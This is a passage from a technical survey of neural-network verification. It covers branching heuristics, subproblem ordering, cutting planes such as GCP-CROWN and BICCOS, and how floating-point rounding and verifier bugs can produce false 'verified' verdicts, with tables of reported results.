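The simulations can also prove that a neuron is stable, because the weaker of the bounds from the two sides of a split holds for the whole subproblem. For example, the triangle relaxation gives the second-layer neuron z3 = h1 + h2 - 2.5 an upper bound of 0.5, which leaves it unstable. After simulated splits on z1 and z2, its upper bound is at most -0.5 in all four cases, so the verifier can treat z3 as off for the rest of the search, whichever neuron it splits next.

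Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN. They consider it unsound there because CROWN's bounds can become looser when a neuron's range narrows. For example, CROWN uses the lower line h ≥ 0 for a neuron with bounds -3 and 2, but h ≥ z for one with bounds -1 and 2, which allows h to fall to -1. Looser bounds can be less useful, but looseness alone does not make them invalid. If a neuron is provably off on both sides of a split, it is off throughout the subproblem, whatever method proved it. A more practical obstacle is that α,β-CROWN normally updates only the bounds of the neurons it splits, so simulating a split would provide little information about the others.

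### What lookahead gains

The next table shows how many problems Marabou solved with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Davis and colleagues combined lookahead with BaBSR and with pseudo-impact, a rule that favours neurons whose earlier splits had the largest effect. NAP contains properties defined by patterns of active neurons, NN4Sys contains networks used in computer systems, and the MNIST rows give the number of layers and the units per layer.

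| Problems | Total | BaBSR | BaBSR + lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact + lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST 20×20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST 2×256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST 4×256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST 6×256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

Davis and colleagues report that lookahead solved up to 57% more problems, with the largest gain on NAP, where the number solved rose from 30 to 47. Marabou solved few NAP problems without lookahead, and four of the nine lookahead settings tested on NAP solved only 36. Over all six sets, lookahead solved 3% more problems with BaBSR and 2% more with pseudo-impact. In a separate test on NAP and NN4Sys, fixing neurons during the simulations did not increase the number solved, but it reduced the average time on NN4Sys from 148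 to 115 seconds.

In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved 619 of 1,072 image problems and FSB solved 617. On the problems that needed a search and had no counterexample, the average speedup was 15 to 24%, depending on the network. The gain is probably smaller because FSB already simulates one split at every node.

Two Marabou runs show when the additional computation saves time. On an easy NAP problem, lookahead raised the total time from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, nearly all of it spent on simulation. On a hard NN4Sys problem, seven seconds of simulation reduced the total time from 538 to 66 seconds.

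### The order of subproblems

A verifier also has to choose which open subproblem to process next. If the property holds, the verifier must close every branch, so the order makes little difference unless the verifier learns constraints from closed subproblems. If there is a counterexample, a good order can end the search early.

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, rank subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. Their verifier, Oliva, gives each open subproblem the score

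λ·(depth/K) + (1 - λ)·(bound/lowest bound),

where K is the number of ReLUs in the network and λ is 0.5 in the main tests. A very negative bound suggests a violation. A negative bound deep in the tree is also more suspicious, because fewer relaxed neurons remain to explain it.

The greedy version always expands the subproblem with the highest score. Another version uses simulated annealing, which allows more random choices at the start. As it moves down the tree, it picks a child at random with probability exp(-d/T), where d is the difference between the children's scores. T starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per iteration, so for d = 0.1 this probability falls from about 90% to 13% after 300 iterations.

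On 690 image problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds, greedy Oliva solved 539 and the annealing version solved 510. A baseline that used the same bounds and splitting rule but processed subproblems in the order they were created solved 276. Greedy Oliva's median speedup over this baseline was 2.2x, and its maximum was 81x. The gains were largest on problems with counterexamples.

These results probably overstate the advantage over GPU verifiers, because every tool ran on an eight-core machine without a GPU. α,β-CROWN solved 307 of the problems under these conditions. The baseline is also weaker than common practice, since Bunel and colleagues already processed the subproblem with the lowest bound first, and the 2021 GPU verifier with FSB fills its batches the same way. Oliva's greedy order is very similar to this, because in a network with 3,172 ReLUs, a depth of 20 adds only 0.003 to the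 score, while the bound can contribute up to 0.5. A gradient attack before the search would also find many of the counterexamples.

ABONN, an earlier verifier by some of the same researchers, chooses subproblems by Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against rarely visited ones. On 34 problems with counterexamples, repeated runs of the annealing version often succeeded on the hardest ones where ABONN failed, partly because it had several attempts.

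### Learned branching

Lu and Kumar's graph network takes the structure of the network being verified as input and learns to imitate strong branching. If its choice looks unsatisfactory, the verifier falls back on BaBSR. The graph network beat BaBSR on all three CIFAR-10 networks in the table above but lost to FSB, which needs no training.

*Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning to choose splits in Marabou. The policy's inputs are each unstable neuron's bounds, its scores under existing splitting rules, and the search depth. The policy first learns to imitate those rules and then improves by trial and error. After each split, it receives a penalty equal to the number of splits in the resulting subtree divided by 2^k - 1, the largest possible number with k unstable neurons. For large k this penalty is close to zero even if the subtree is big, so most of the feedback probably comes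 from splits deep in the tree, where k is smaller.

On the ACAS Xu safety properties, the learned policy solved 147 of 170 problems, BaBSR solved 145, and polarity, which favours neurons whose bounds are balanced around zero, solved 143. On 2,970 robustness problems, the policy solved 2,848, polarity 2,826 and BaBSR 2,794. The policy took 10% less time on average than polarity on the first set and 6% less on the second, although it needed more solver iterations on both. The paper's largest reported reduction, 56%, is relative to pseudo-impact, which did much worse than the other rules.

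Training took about two hours for each set. Compared with polarity, the learned policy saved a total of about 3.7 hours on the safety properties and 17 hours on the robustness problems, so training saves time overall only for users with many related problems. *Learning to Split* tested the policies only on ACAS Xu networks and leaves transfer to other networks for future work. In every test, pseudo-impact rather than the learned policy chose the first three splits, which are the ones nearest the root.

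## Which extra constraints shrink the search?

A good choice of split makes the search tree smaller but doesn't change the relaxation. A verifier can also add constraints that remove behaviours that the network cannot produce from the relaxation, so that subproblems close earlier. These constraints save time only if they reduce the number of subproblems by a larger factor than they increase the time per subproblem.

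### The limit on treating each ReLU separately

If a verifier describes each ReLU only through its own pre-activation z, its bound can be no tighter than the one from the triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues measured this limit by solving every linear program exactly. They also proved that keeping each ReLU exact and linking the layers with Lagrange multipliers gives, at best, the same bound as the linear program.

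In the two-neuron example, this limit is -0.5. The neuron bounds of -2 and 2 are already exact, so no choice of slopes can raise it.

The table shows results for several small classifiers of handwritten digits. Its last three columns give the share of test images that each method failed to prove robust, including those with real counterexamples. The mixed-integer solver could run for up to an hour per image.

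| Hidden layers | Training | ε | Attack succeeded | Mixed-integer solver | Best linear programs | Fixed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100 | Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| 2 × 100 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| 1 × 500 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 11.5% | 30.8% | 60.1% | 67.5% |
| 2 × 100 | Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| 2 × 100 | Certified | 0.3 | 57.3% | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

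In the network with one hidden layer, the neuron bounds are exact because the pixels vary independently, so the gap of 29 percentage points between the linear programs and the mixed-integer solver comes entirely from the triangle relaxation. The gap almost disappears with certified training, which tends to produce networks that a relaxation approximates well.

Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest perturbation each method could certify, using ten images from each dataset. For digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, an attack needed a perturbation 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified one to succeed. Some of this gap may be due to weak attacks rather than weak proofs.

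They trace the loss to treating the range of each neuron in a layer separately, to errors that build up from layer to layer, and to the error that each unstable neuron adds. Branching removes the error of one unstable neuron at a time, while most of the constraints below restore some of the missing dependence between values.

### Constraints on all the inputs of a neuron

Because the triangle ignores which inputs produced z, Anderson and colleagues derived constraints that use the inputs directly. In the example, the first unit is h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2). Since x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative,

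h1 ≤ 1 + x2.

The second unit is h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2), and the same argument gives

h2 ≤ 1 - x2.

Adding these gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 2.5 - 2 = 0.5. This is the exact minimum, and it proves the property without any splits.

The general form applies to a unit h = ReLU(w·x + b) whose inputs lie in a box. For each input i, let Li be the end of its range where the term wi·xi is smallest, and Ui the end where it is largest. For any subset I of the inputs,

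h ≤ Σ(i in I) wi(xi - Li(1 - a)) + a·(b + Σ(i not in I) wi·Ui),

where a is the binary variable of the ReLU. If a = 1, the right-hand side is the weighted sum with the terms outside I replaced by their largest values, so it is at least h. If a = 0, it is a sum of non-negative terms, and h is 0. Choosing all the inputs or none of them gives the two upper constraints of the big-M encoding. In the example, I = {x2} gives h1 ≤ 1 + x2.

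With these constraints added, the binary variable a is 0 or 1 at every corner of a single neuron's relaxation, so no tighter linear description of that neuron exists. But a neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets of inputs, each with its own constraint. Anderson and colleagues proved that none of these constraints is redundant, and writing them all down is impossible even for a small image.

A solver can instead start with the big-M encoding, solve the relaxation, and add a constraint only if the solution violates it. Each input contributes separately, so the solver can find the most violated constraint in time proportional to n. It puts input i in I if wi(xi - Li(1 - a)) is smaller than a·wi·Ui, and leaves it out otherwise.

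The relaxed solution of the example has x1 = 1, x2 = 0, a1 = 0.75 and h1 = 1.5. For x1, the two terms are 1.25 and 0.75. The first term is larger, so x1 stays out of I. For x2, they are 0.25 and 0.75. The first is smaller, so x2 goes in I. The resulting limit on h1 is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which h1 = 1.5 violates. The same steps for the second unit give h2 ≤ 1 - x2, and the next relaxation proves the property.

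Another exact description of a neuron avoids the exponentially large family of constraints by giving each neuron its own copy of its inputs. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, these copies raise the number of continuous variables from 984 to about 89,000.

Anderson and colleagues compared the formulations on two digit classifiers with 692 ReLUs. They gave Gurobi one thread and up to 30 minutes for each of 100 problems per network. The times are shifted geometric means, which give very slow runs less weight than ordinary averages do.

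| Formulation | Ordinary training | Training that favours small weights |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M, no cutting planes | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |
| Big-M, Gurobi's own cutting planes | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Copied inputs | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| Big-M, constraints added from the new family | 174 s | 9.2 s |

Big-M with Gurobi's own cutting planes timed out on 79 problems for the first network. On the second network, the new family solved every problem in under two minutes. The new family gained more there partly because 73% of the ReLUs were stable, compared with 28% on the first network.

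A later GPU verifier used a dual form of these constraints within branch-and-bound. Zhang and colleagues list its results on the small CIFAR-10 networks next to those of Lagrangian decomposition, with the same rule for choosing splits. On the Base network, the tighter constraints cut the average number of subproblems from 195,480 to 12,005, but the average time fell only from 808 to 382 seconds because each subproblem took almost eight times as long. On the Deep network, where the search trees were already smaller, the time fell by less than a third.

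### Constraints on several neurons at once

Even a perfect description of each neuron can miss how two neurons depend on each other. Let x range over [-1, 1], and let h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(-x). The difference h1 - h2 always equals x, so the margin

m = x - h1 + h2 + 0.25

is 0.25 everywhere. At x = 0, however, the separate triangles allow h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0, which gives m = -0.25. The constraints of Anderson and colleagues don't help, because each unit has only one input. Adding the joint constraint h1 - h2 = x makes the bound exact. ReluSplitter, the tool that makes networks harder to verify, inserts pairs of ReLUs with the same kind of dependence.

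PRIMA generates joint constraints for groups of neurons and passes them to a linear-program solver. MN-BaB, the verifier from *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, uses such constraints in bound propagation and adds a search. Each MN-BaB constraint covers a few neurons in one layer. The table gives the share of 200 CIFAR-10 images that each verifier proved robust and the average time per image, as Zhang and colleagues report.

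| Network | PRIMA | MN-BaB | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 41.5%, 4.8 s | 42.5%, 68 s | 44.0%, 5.8 s |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 45.0%, 4.9 s | 46.0%, 38 s | 46.0%, 5.6 s |
| CNN-A-Mix | 37.5%, 34 s | 35.0%, 140 s | 41.5%, 50 s |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 48.5%, 7.0 s | 49.0%, 71 s | 50.5%, 5.9 s |

β-CROWN, which has no joint constraints, did at least as well on all four networks. MN-BaB had up to ten minutes per image, so a short time limit probably does not explain its results. These constraints took so long to generate and use that a faster search through more subproblems was the better choice.

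One way to reduce this work is to generate joint constraints for only a few neurons. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, do this in Marabou before the search starts. Their method

1. bounds every neuron with an ordinary relaxation that treats neurons separately,
2. selects a small set of neurons with a rule normally used to choose splits,
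3. generates joint constraints for those neurons,
4. uses the constraints to tighten the neuron bounds, and repeats the process if necessary.

The second step builds on splitting rules, which are already designed to find neurons whose relaxation is too loose. If the new bounds contradict each other, no counterexample exists, so the property holds and no search is needed.

Shmuel and Katz report that, on fully connected digit classifiers, Marabou solved 49% more robustness problems with this method than without it, and took 17% less time. They compared the method with other ways of tightening bounds in Marabou, so the results do not show how it would perform in a GPU verifier.

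Semidefinite programs capture dependence between neurons by including the products of their values as variables, but they were slower and less successful than β-CROWN. Neither they nor the triangle relaxation is always tighter. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron.

SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method, uses semidefinite programming to derive a linear bound that fits into ordinary bound propagation. It is designed for l2 balls, for which bounding each value separately is especially loose. The box around a ball of radius r in n dimensions has corners at distance r√n from the centre, or about 55r for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. SDP-CROWN accounts for the ball's shape with one extra parameter per layer, so it avoids solving a full semidefinite program.

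### Cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver

Mixed-integer solvers generate many kinds of cutting plane automatically, and some of these link neurons in layers far apart. Zhang and colleagues built GCP-CROWN to use them in bound propagation. It accepts any constraint of the form

weighted sum of the z, h and a variables ≤ d,

where the variables can come from any layer. As with neuron splits in β-CROWN, the constraint gets a multiplier β ≥ 0. The verifier then bounds the margin plus β·(sum - d), which is never above the margin for an allowed solution.

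Take the cutting plane h1 + h2 ≤ 2 from the running example. For β between 0 and 1, the expression becomes

2.5 - h1 - h2 + β(h1 + h2 - 2) = 2.5 - 2β - (1 - β)(h1 + h2).

The ordinary backward pass gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, so the bound is -0.5 + β. Setting β = 0 gives the old bound, and β = 1 gives the exact minimum, 0.5. The verifier tunes β by gradient steps, as it does for splits.

Ordinary bound propagation doesn't include the binary variables a, because the triangle relaxation eliminates them. But many of the solver's strongest cutting planes contain these variables, so GCP-CROWN restores the two big-M constraints h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z - l(1 - a) and gives each its own multiplier.

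Suppose the backward pass reaches an unstable neuron with the coefficient -p on h, where p is positive, and the cutting planes contribute a total coefficient q on a. Minimising over a between 0 and 1, with the best multipliers, gives an upper line with slope

(u - q/p)/(u - l),

limited to between 0 and 1. If q = 0, this is the usual upper edge of the triangle. A cutting plane on the binaries thus changes the slope of the line.

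For instance, suppose a cutting plane requires the first neuron to be on, so that a1 ≥ 1. Its multiplier adds β(1 - a1) to the margin, and q = -β. With l = -2, u = 2 and p = 1, the upper line becomes

h1 ≤ (2 + β)·z1/4 + 1 - β/2

once the constant β is included. At β = 0 this is (z1 + 2)/2. As β rises to 2, the line turns about the point (2, 2) until it is h1 ≤ z1, the exact line for a neuron that is on.

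Zhang and colleagues obtained the cutting planes from CPLEX, because Gurobi could not export its own. They switched off branching in CPLEX and ran one copy for each rival class on the CPU while the GPU searched. After each round, the GPU search collected any new cutting planes. CPLEX derived them all from the original problem, before any splits, so they were valid in every subproblem. If CPLEX produced nothing in time, the verifier ran as β-CROWN.

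The verifier also searched in a different order. When the open subproblems did not all fit in a batch, it processed those with the highest bounds first, leaving the harder ones until more cutting planes were available. Similarly, it started with the rival class that looked easiest to rule out.

The table gives the average time, the average number of subproblems and the share of timeouts on the small CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit. α-CROWN + MIP is the hybrid that computes neuron bounds on a GPU and uses Gurobi for the search.

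| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 118 s, 208,018, 3% | 78 s, 116,913, 2% | 5.7 s, 41, 0% |
| α-CROWN + MIP | 336 s, 8,523, 3% | 204 s, 2,030, 0% | 77 s, 1,364, 0% |
| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s, 2,581, 0% | 3.0 s, 2,095, 0% | 3.9 s, 111, 0% |

On Base, GCP-CROWN needed about 1/80 as many subproblems as β-CROWN, though each took nearly three times as long. The average time fell by a factor of 29, but most of β-CROWN's average came from three timeouts. GCP-CROWN also solved those three problems, which matters more than the lower average. On Deep, β-CROWN already needed few subproblems, so there was little room to reduce the number further.

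GCP-CROWN also led by a wide margin on the harder oval21 problems from the 2021 competition. It verified 22 or 23 of the 30 (the paper gives both numbers). The best competition entries verified 11, α-CROWN + MIP verified 15, and Venus2, which adds its own constraints on dependent neurons and uses a mixed-integer solver, verified 17. On residual networks, GCP-CROWN verified 63 of 72 problems, five more than α,β-CROWN's competition entry, in about half the average time.

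### Learning from closed subproblems

BICCOS (Zhou et al.) infers cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search itself, so it does not depend on a solver that scales poorly to large networks.

When a verifier closes a subproblem, it has proved that no counterexample has that combination of neuron states. Let P be the neurons fixed on in the subproblem, and N those fixed off. Any counterexample must differ from this combination in at least one neuron, so

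Σ(i in P) (1 - ai) + Σ(i in N) ai ≥ 1.

The left-hand side counts the neurons whose state differs from their state in the closed case. In the running example, the search first closes the case z1 ≤ 0, which gives a1 ≥ 1. It later closes the case z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0, which gives (1 - a1) + a2 ≥ 1, which simplifies to a2 ≥ a1.

These constraints remove real behaviours of the network as well as false ones. This is safe because the verifier has already proved the property for the real behaviours they remove. But the bound then applies only to the remaining inputs and may be higher than the true minimum over the whole input set.

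In this basic form, the constraints do not shrink the rest of the same search tree. Every other open subproblem lies on the opposite side of at least one split, so at least one neuron already differs. In the example, the only subproblem left after the second closure has both neurons on, so a2 ≥ a1 already holds there.

Zhou and colleagues solve this by removing neurons from the constraint. Often only some of the splits in a closed subproblem were needed to prove the property. In the example, the property can be proved with z2 ≤ 0 alone, so the verifier can replace a2 ≥ a1 with a2 ≥ 1. A constraint on k neurons excludes one in 2^k of all on/off patterns, so each neuron removed doubles the number excluded.

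To find shorter constraints, BICCOS

1. scores each split by how much it raised the lower bound when the search added it,
2. keeps every split with a positive multiplier, and drops a set percentage of the others, starting with the lowest scores,
3. computes the bound again with only the remaining splits,
4. saves the shorter constraint if the bound still proves the property, and repeats the process until the proof fails.

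It also merges constraints where it can. For example, a1 + a2 ≤ 1 and a1 ≤ a2 together imply 2·a1 ≤ 1. Since a1 is 0 or 1, it must be 0. In the relaxation, the constraint a1 = 0 is stronger than either original constraint alone.

Shorter constraints also come from subproblems near the root, so BICCOS explores the tree level by level. Before the main search, it briefly grows several trees with different first splits. A constraint from one tree applies in all the others. If one tree splits z1 first and another splits z2 first, they produce the constraints a1 ≥ 1 and a2 ≥ 1. With both constraints, the bound on the original problem is 0.5. Growing two trees also requires computing five bounds, so this saves nothing in a small example, but in a large search one constraint may help close thousands of subproblems. After a short time, BICCOS keeps only the tree it has expanded most often.

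The original GCP-CROWN could not correctly handle constraints on binary variables that the search had already fixed. Zhou and colleagues extended the backward pass so that every subproblem can share one list of constraints, which is faster than rewriting the list for each subproblem.

They reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN for comparison. The first table covers small networks, with 200 images each and a limit of 200 seconds. "Upper limit" is the share of images on which an attack failed.

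| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0%, 3.5 s | 70.5%, 7.3 s | 75.5%, 13 s | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%, 5.2 s | 48.5%, 4.8 s | 49.0%, 4.3 s | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5%, 4.8 s | 47.5%, 9.7 s | 48.5%, 10 s | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5%, 6.4 s | 49.0%, 10 s | 54.5%, 18 s | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0%, 3.2 s | 58.5%, 8.3 s | 62.0%, 9.6 s | 63.5% |

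Average times rose on most of these networks, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the additional, harder problems that BICCOS solved. On CNN-B-Adv, much of the gain came from growing several trees. BICCOS can also use the solver's cutting planes on small networks, so the comparison does not always isolate the effect of the constraints derived from closed subproblems.

The second table counts the competition problems that each method verified. Except for oval21, they use networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

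| Problems | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval21, 2022 sample | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

On the large networks, the solver's cutting planes gave no benefit, and GCP-CROWN was slightly slower than β-CROWN. BICCOS verified 2 to 6 more problems in each set and was faster on average, taking 14 seconds on TinyImageNet compared with 29 for β-CROWN. Even so, most of the difficult problems remained unsolved. On CIFAR-100, 43 problems still had neither a proof nor a known counterexample.

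NeuralSAT records similar information as clauses, the form used by logical constraint solvers. After closing the case z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0, it would learn the clause "the first neuron is off or the second is on". Once the search fixes the first neuron on, the clause forces the second on without a split. Such solvers also analyse each failure to find a shorter clause, and sometimes restart the search while keeping the learned clauses. As with BICCOS, a clause is more useful in a new search tree than in the one that produced it.

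The main difference is that a linear constraint can take effect earlier than a clause. A clause fixes a neuron only when all its other conditions have failed, but a linear constraint can tighten the relaxation while several of its binaries are still fractional. However, checking a clause takes almost no computation, while every linear constraint adds a multiplier that the verifier has to tune.

### Shrinking the input box and the neuron ranges

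Constraints can also exclude parts of the input set that the verifier has already proved safe. In the running example, the first backward pass gives

m ≥ 0.5 - x1.

A counterexample needs a margin of 0 or less, so it must have x1 ≥ 0.5. The verifier can therefore discard three quarters of the box. On the remaining part, both pre-activations lie in [-0.5, 2], and the upper line of each ReLU becomes h ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4. A second pass then gives

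m ≥ 1.7 - 1.6·x1 ≥ 0.1,

which proves the property. Two passes replace the five-node search.

Clip-and-Verify, added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, applies this idea throughout the search. It uses the linear bound on the margin and the conditions from neuron splits. It handles many subproblems together on the GPU without an external solver.

The box usually shrinks less when the network has more inputs. Suppose the linear bound has a minimum of -B, where B is positive, and input i has coefficient Ai and a range of width wi. A counterexample can then lie only in a fraction B/(|Ai|·wi) of that range, or anywhere in it if this ratio is 1 or more. In the example the fraction is 0.5/2, or a quarter. For an image with 3,072 inputs, each input usually contributes very little to the bound, so its range shrinks only if B is already close to zero. Shrinking the box is therefore most useful for controllers and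 other networks with few inputs.

For image networks, the verifier can use the same constraint to tighten the neuron bounds directly. To bound a pre-activation z from below, it minimises z + λ·L(x) over the box, where L(x) is the linear bound on the margin and λ ≥ 0 is a multiplier. Since L(x) is at most 0 at any counterexample, the result is a valid lower bound on z for the inputs that still matter. In the example, λ = 1 gives

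z1 ≥ x1 + x2 + 0.5 - x1 = x2 + 0.5 ≥ -0.5,

instead of -2. Deeper neurons have linear bounds of their own from earlier passes, which the verifier can use in place of z. This takes much less computation than a new backward pass for every hidden neuron, the step that β-CROWN leaves out after the root to save time.

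## What does a "verified" verdict guarantee, and when can it be wrong?

A "verified" verdict is a claim that the margin is positive at every point of the input set. The claim can be false if the verifier mishandles rounding errors or contains a bug. It can also fail for the deployed network if that network's computations differ slightly from those of the network in the proof. Even a true claim covers only the property and inputs the user specified.

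### Rounding errors in the verifier

The proofs behind verification methods assume exact real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. On a machine that keeps three decimal digits, 1/3 becomes 0.333, and adding 0.333 three times gives 0.999. A verifier that took 0.999 as an upper bound on 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 would "prove" that the sum is below 1, when it is exactly 1.

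Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can produce false verdicts in practice. For a pretrained network, they found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks on which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. They concluded that a verification system must model rounding or conservatively allow for it, both in its own calculations and in the network's.

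Another weakness of mixed-integer solvers is that they accept a constraint as satisfied if the violation is below a small tolerance. For example, if a solver treats a binary variable of 0.000001 as 0 and the big-M constant is 10,000, a unit that should be off can still output 0.01. This error can only produce a false counterexample, which running the network would expose. An error that closes a subproblem too early is more serious, because it leaves no input to check. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the solver behind a complete verifier. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity note in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that sound verifiers based on bound propagation do not have this particular weakness.

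For an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the margin, so they matter mainly when the true minimum margin is close to zero. If rounding can change the margin by at most η, a verifier can require a lower bound above η instead of above 0. Proving a value for η is hard because an adversary who chooses the weights can make the errors large.

### Directed rounding

Interval arithmetic can account for its own rounding errors. A processor normally rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent. With directed rounding, the verifier instead rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the three-digit example, 1/3 lies between 0.333 and 0.334, and the sum of three copies lies between 0.999 and 1.01. The interval is slightly wider than necessary, but it contains the true value of 1.

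The developers of PyRAT, another verifier based on bound propagation, claim floating-point soundness only on CPUs, where it uses directed rounding. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, explain that PyRAT's GPU version relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that does not let a program control the rounding direction. The limitation comes from the library, since GPUPoly already uses directed rounding on GPUs. α,β-CROWN, which is also built on PyTorch, can run in double precision, which makes rounding errors much smaller but does not bound them.

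Tsao and Talbot presented their solver, JET, at a workshop in July 2026. JET performs interval arithmetic with directed rounding on a GPU and splits the input box. They compared it with four other verifiers on nine problems from SAT ReLU, the benchmark whose correct verdicts are known in advance. They gave each verifier five minutes per problem and switched off the attacks that some verifiers run before the search.

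| Verifier | Hardware | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | CPU or GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT | GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou | CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | CPU or GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Every wrong verdict was "verified" for a property that was false. PyRAT made no errors on the CPU, but it settled only one problem. Tsao and Talbot attribute this low count to the time the processor spends repeatedly switching its rounding direction.

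Nine problems are too few to estimate an error rate, and the settings were unusual. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no errors on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where they used attacks and a mixed-integer solver. The problems are also exceptionally sensitive, because a counterexample must have a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, and the network can meet these limits only with outputs of exactly 1 and 0. Even a tiny rounding error can therefore change the verdict, but so can a bug in how a verifier handles equality, and the test does not distinguish between these causes.

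The attacks may also have hidden the fault in normal use. If an attack finds the counterexample first, the verifier never reaches the faulty part of its search.

### Rounding in the deployed network

A verifier can compute correct bounds for a network in exact arithmetic and still be wrong about the program that runs on a device. The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the terms. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 - 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and drops the 1. The reordered sum 2⁵³ - 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the terms of a long sum in a different order on each run, so the same device can produce different outputs for the same input.

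Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the ideal network, and practically sound if it correctly bounds every output the deployed network can produce. The sum above shows the difference. Interval arithmetic with directed rounding, applied in the second order, returns exactly 1, which is correct in real arithmetic, but a device that adds in the first order outputs 0. Verifying with more digits would not help, because the device would still output 0.

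Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in most environments but change their classifications when run with a particular precision or order of operations. All the well-known verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Jia and Rinard's earlier attack worked only when the verifier and the deployed network used different precisions, but these networks can cause a wrong verdict even when the precision is the same.

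Such an attack requires control over the weights and knowledge of the hardware and software that will run the network, so it matters most to someone verifying a network from an untrusted supplier. Rounding can also matter without a malicious supplier. Szász and colleagues cite Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025), who produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations.

One solution is to fix the order and precision of the arithmetic operations in deployment and verify that exact computation. Another is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point and makes the rounding error easier to bound. Both options restrict how the deployed network can use its hardware.

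### Hidden counterexamples

Programming errors can also make a verifier unsound. They are difficult to notice on hard problems, where no other tool can check a claimed proof. In the 2023 competition, Marabou returned "verified" for every problem in a set about vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on the attention mechanism of language models. No participant had found a counterexample for any of them. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound because of how it used an external solver.

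Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, designed a benchmark to catch such errors. They planted counterexamples in networks during training and made them hard for ordinary attacks to find. For each network, their method

1. takes a set of inputs and chooses a random perturbed input and a wrong class for half of them,
2. trains the network to give each chosen input its wrong class, but only by a small margin, because a large one would make it easier to find,
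3. trains the network at the same time to classify other perturbed inputs correctly, including those that attacks found in recent rounds of training,
4. discards every planted counterexample that a stronger attack finds, or that the network classifies correctly after all.

The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so a developer cannot pass the test by answering "violated" every time. The benchmark has 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks, which include fully connected and convolutional networks and vision transformers, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units. Zhou and colleagues found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

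The α,β-CROWN team then proposed a version for the annual competition. In 2025, every problem in it had a counterexample, so *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* treats any claimed proof there as a likely sign of a bug. Passing the test does not show that a verifier is sound, because a bug may affect only types of layer or property that the test doesn't include.

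The ACT verifier includes a simpler check, which runs the network on sample inputs and compares each neuron's value with the bounds computed for it. If a value falls outside its bounds, the verifier has a bug, whatever the final verdict. This check also works on problems with no known answer.

A verdict can also be wrong if the verifier parses the property incorrectly. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of the VNN-LIB format had no precise grammar or shared parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The second version has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

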